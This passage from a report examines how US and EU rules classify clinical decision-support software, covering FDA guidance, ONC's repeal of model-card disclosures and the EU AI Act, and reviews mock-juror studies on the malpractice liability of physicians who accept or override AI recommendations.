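Software for decisions that aren't urgent can still fail the test if its developer doesn't adequately explain the basis for its advice. FDA describes a tool that reads a patient's record and lists follow-up options after a mammogram. The clinician has time to think and receives several options, but FDA classifies the tool as a device because the developer doesn't adequately disclose which information the tool used, details of the data behind it or the variables that most influenced its advice.

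To avoid this, developers should identify the inputs, describe in plain language how they built and tested the model, and point out when a patient's data are missing or unexpected. The 2026 guidance adds that developers should put the most relevant details first and avoid overloading the reader.

An information synthesis can therefore help a recommendation qualify, because it shows the facts behind the advice. A recommendation with no patient data would have a weaker case for qualifying than the same recommendation below a clear table of that data, provided the clinician had time to read the table.

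### A sliding scale for generative AI

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, such as language models. The paper sorts software by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels of independence: non-directive information, information that directs an action, action under a professional's supervision, and full autonomy.

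This scheme would distinguish the two designs more directly than the current test. Both trauma displays could contribute to a child's death if wrong, so they would score about the same for harm, but the synthesis would be non-directive, while "Transfusion recommended" would direct an action. The girl's 36% risk estimate, shown alone, would probably also count as non-directive, since the paper uses a cardiovascular risk score as its example of that level.

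FDA acknowledges that the two kinds of information may differ only in degree, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). For example, a chatbot conversation can become more directive as it continues. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) adds that FDA would judge directiveness by substance, so telling the user to consult a doctor would not make an instruction less directive.

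The paper changes no policy. FDA took comments until October 19 and received more than 500, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

### Disclosure in US health records

A separate set of federal rules covers electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. Since January 2025, certified software that supplies a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about it. These include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known limits, its training data and how well it performs, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

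ONC's final rule of October 2026 eliminates the "model card" disclosure requirement and removes 14 certification criteria (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). The rule takes effect 60 days after its publication, which was scheduled for October 28, except for a few provisions that start on January 1, 2027 (ONC, 2026, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*).

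When ONC proposed the change, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The first reason is plausible, because few clinicians will read 31 facts during a shift, and few of the trauma physicians surveyed wanted such details. But a hospital choosing a system has more time to read them.

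The repeal affects predictive tools more than tools that synthesize information, because developers had to disclose the 31 facts for the predictive ones. It doesn't change FDA's guidance, so developers who want an exemption from device rules still have a reason to disclose much of the same information.

### The European Union

Whether software recommends an action matters less under European law. Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and class III, the highest class, if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The regulation does not exempt advice that a clinician can review.

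Software that only stores or transmits records is not a medical device. In a 2017 case brought by the French industry group Snitem and Philips France, the EU's Court of Justice held that software can be a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect drug interactions or excessive doses, even if it doesn't act on the body. By the same reasoning, software that marks abnormal findings in its synthesis for a treatment decision is probably a medical device.

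The two designs might still belong to different classes. Guidance from the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group bases the class partly on how much the software's information contributes to the decision. For a patient in critical condition, it suggests class III for software that diagnoses or treats, class IIb for software that drives clinical management and class IIa for software that only informs it. The synthesis could therefore be class IIa and the recommendation class IIb or III. An outside body must assess devices in all three classes.

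The EU's AI Act classes AI in a device that needs outside assessment as "high-risk". The developer must document the AI, explain its limits and design it so that people can oversee it. Those people must be able to disregard its output and must be made aware of automation bias. These duties apply to both designs if they use AI. A table that only compares vital signs with fixed ranges may not meet the Act's definition of AI, but one in which a model selects the findings would meet it.

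The Act was originally due to apply these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to as late as August 2028, and in December it proposed relaxing Rule 11 and moving medical devices out of the part of the Act that applies these duties directly. Developers should check the current text of both laws before relying on these dates.

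### A recommendation as evidence

Regulatory authorization doesn't determine who pays when a patient is harmed. To win a malpractice case in the United States, a patient generally has to show that the clinician failed to provide the care a reasonable clinician would have given, and that this failure caused the injury. An AI recommendation in the patient's record can be relevant to both points.

If the doctor overrides "Transfusion recommended" and the girl suffers brain damage from blood loss, her lawyer can show the jury the recommendation and the time it appeared, as evidence that the danger was recognizable and there was still time to act. The doctor may have had good reasons, such as a clear ultrasound, but will have to explain them to jurors who already know the girl was harmed.

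If the doctor follows the recommendation and the girl has a severe reaction to the blood, the same line may help the defense by showing that the doctor was not alone in thinking she needed blood. It isn't a complete defense, because a reasonable doctor would not follow advice that plainly contradicted the patient's condition.

A synthesis also leaves evidence that a lawyer can use against a doctor. If a table marked a patient's falling blood pressure in red, the lawyer can ask why the doctor did nothing about it. The doctor can answer that the table also showed other findings and that weighing them was a matter of judgment. If the system made a recommendation, the lawyer can argue more simply that the computer was right and the doctor ignored it.

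Fear of that story could make clinicians more willing to accept all advice, which would raise both *u* and *v* in the accuracy formula. If both rose by 0.2, clinicians who are right 56% of the time alone would gain another 3.8 percentage points of accuracy from advice that is right 75% of the time, but would lose 1.2 points with advice that is right 50% of the time. Legal pressure to follow a system therefore helps patients only if the system is more accurate than the clinicians who use it.

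### Experiments with mock jurors

In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) had 2,000 US adults each read one of four stories in which an AI system recommended a drug dose and the patient was later harmed. The AI recommended either standard or nonstandard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected the advice. Participants then judged whether the physician had acted reasonably.

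Jurors judged physicians who were advised to give standard care more favorably if they accepted the advice than if they rejected it. When the AI recommended nonstandard care, physicians who rejected the advice and provided standard care gained no similar protection. Jurors seem to consider both what is normal and what the AI advised. They were less hostile to AI than many legal scholars had expected. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) had predicted in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* that the law would encourage physicians to use AI mainly to confirm standard care, because departing from that standard exposes them to liability.

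In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 US adults to read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. Participants then judged whether the radiologist had met the duty of care, and the researchers treated this judgment as a verdict.

| What the AI did | Sided with the patient: brain bleed | Sided with the patient: lung cancer |
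|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |

When the AI had found the problem the radiologist missed, the share siding with the patient was 14 to 17 points higher than with no AI. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, it gave the radiologist little protection, and the difference from no AI was not significant in either case. AI therefore adds more legal risk when it disagrees with the clinician than it removes when it agrees.

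Some participants learned that half of the AI's positive findings were false alarms. This lowered the share siding with the patient from 72.9% to 48.8% in the brain bleed case, and had a smaller effect in the lung cancer case.

The girl's doctor could make a similar argument. If the model is accurate, 64 of every 100 children with her 36% risk don't need blood, but the screen recommends it for all of them because their risk exceeds the hospital's 20% threshold. A jury that sees only "Transfusion recommended" won't know that. Showing the risk estimate beside the recommendation, and keeping a record of how often the advice is wrong, could protect clinicians who override it for good reasons. The disclosures that ONC is abolishing included this kind of performance data.

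Unlike jurors in a real trial, participants in these experiments decided alone after reading a short account, without expert witnesses or cross-examination. Most malpractice claims also end before a jury decides them. Neither experiment included an information synthesis, so the idea that a red mark is less damaging than an ignored recommendation remains a guess. Researchers could test it by giving each mock juror the girl's case with one of the two screens in the record.

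### Few court decisions so far

Courts have said little about clinicians who follow or override AI. *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Mello and Guha, 2024) examined more than 800 US injury cases involving software, in and outside health care. Few decisions concerned AI, so it relied mostly on cases about conventional software, and its conclusions about AI are predictions from those cases.

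In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), the family of a patient who suffered brain damage after surgery argued that a confusing software screen had delayed monitoring of his oxygen. A federal appeals court allowed the claim against the software company to continue. The decision shows that a company can face a lawsuit over how its software presents choices, even if the software gives no medical advice, though it didn't establish that the screen was defective.

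The trauma clinicians feared being sued for overriding a recommendation. Studies of mock jurors give this fear some support, but no established line of court decisions confirms it. Courts have more experience with clinical guidelines, which they generally treat as evidence of good care but not conclusive proof of it. If they treat AI recommendations the same way, a doctor who records a sound reason for an override, such as "ultrasound clear, repeating in five minutes", will have a defense, and the recommendation alone won't be enough to overcome it.
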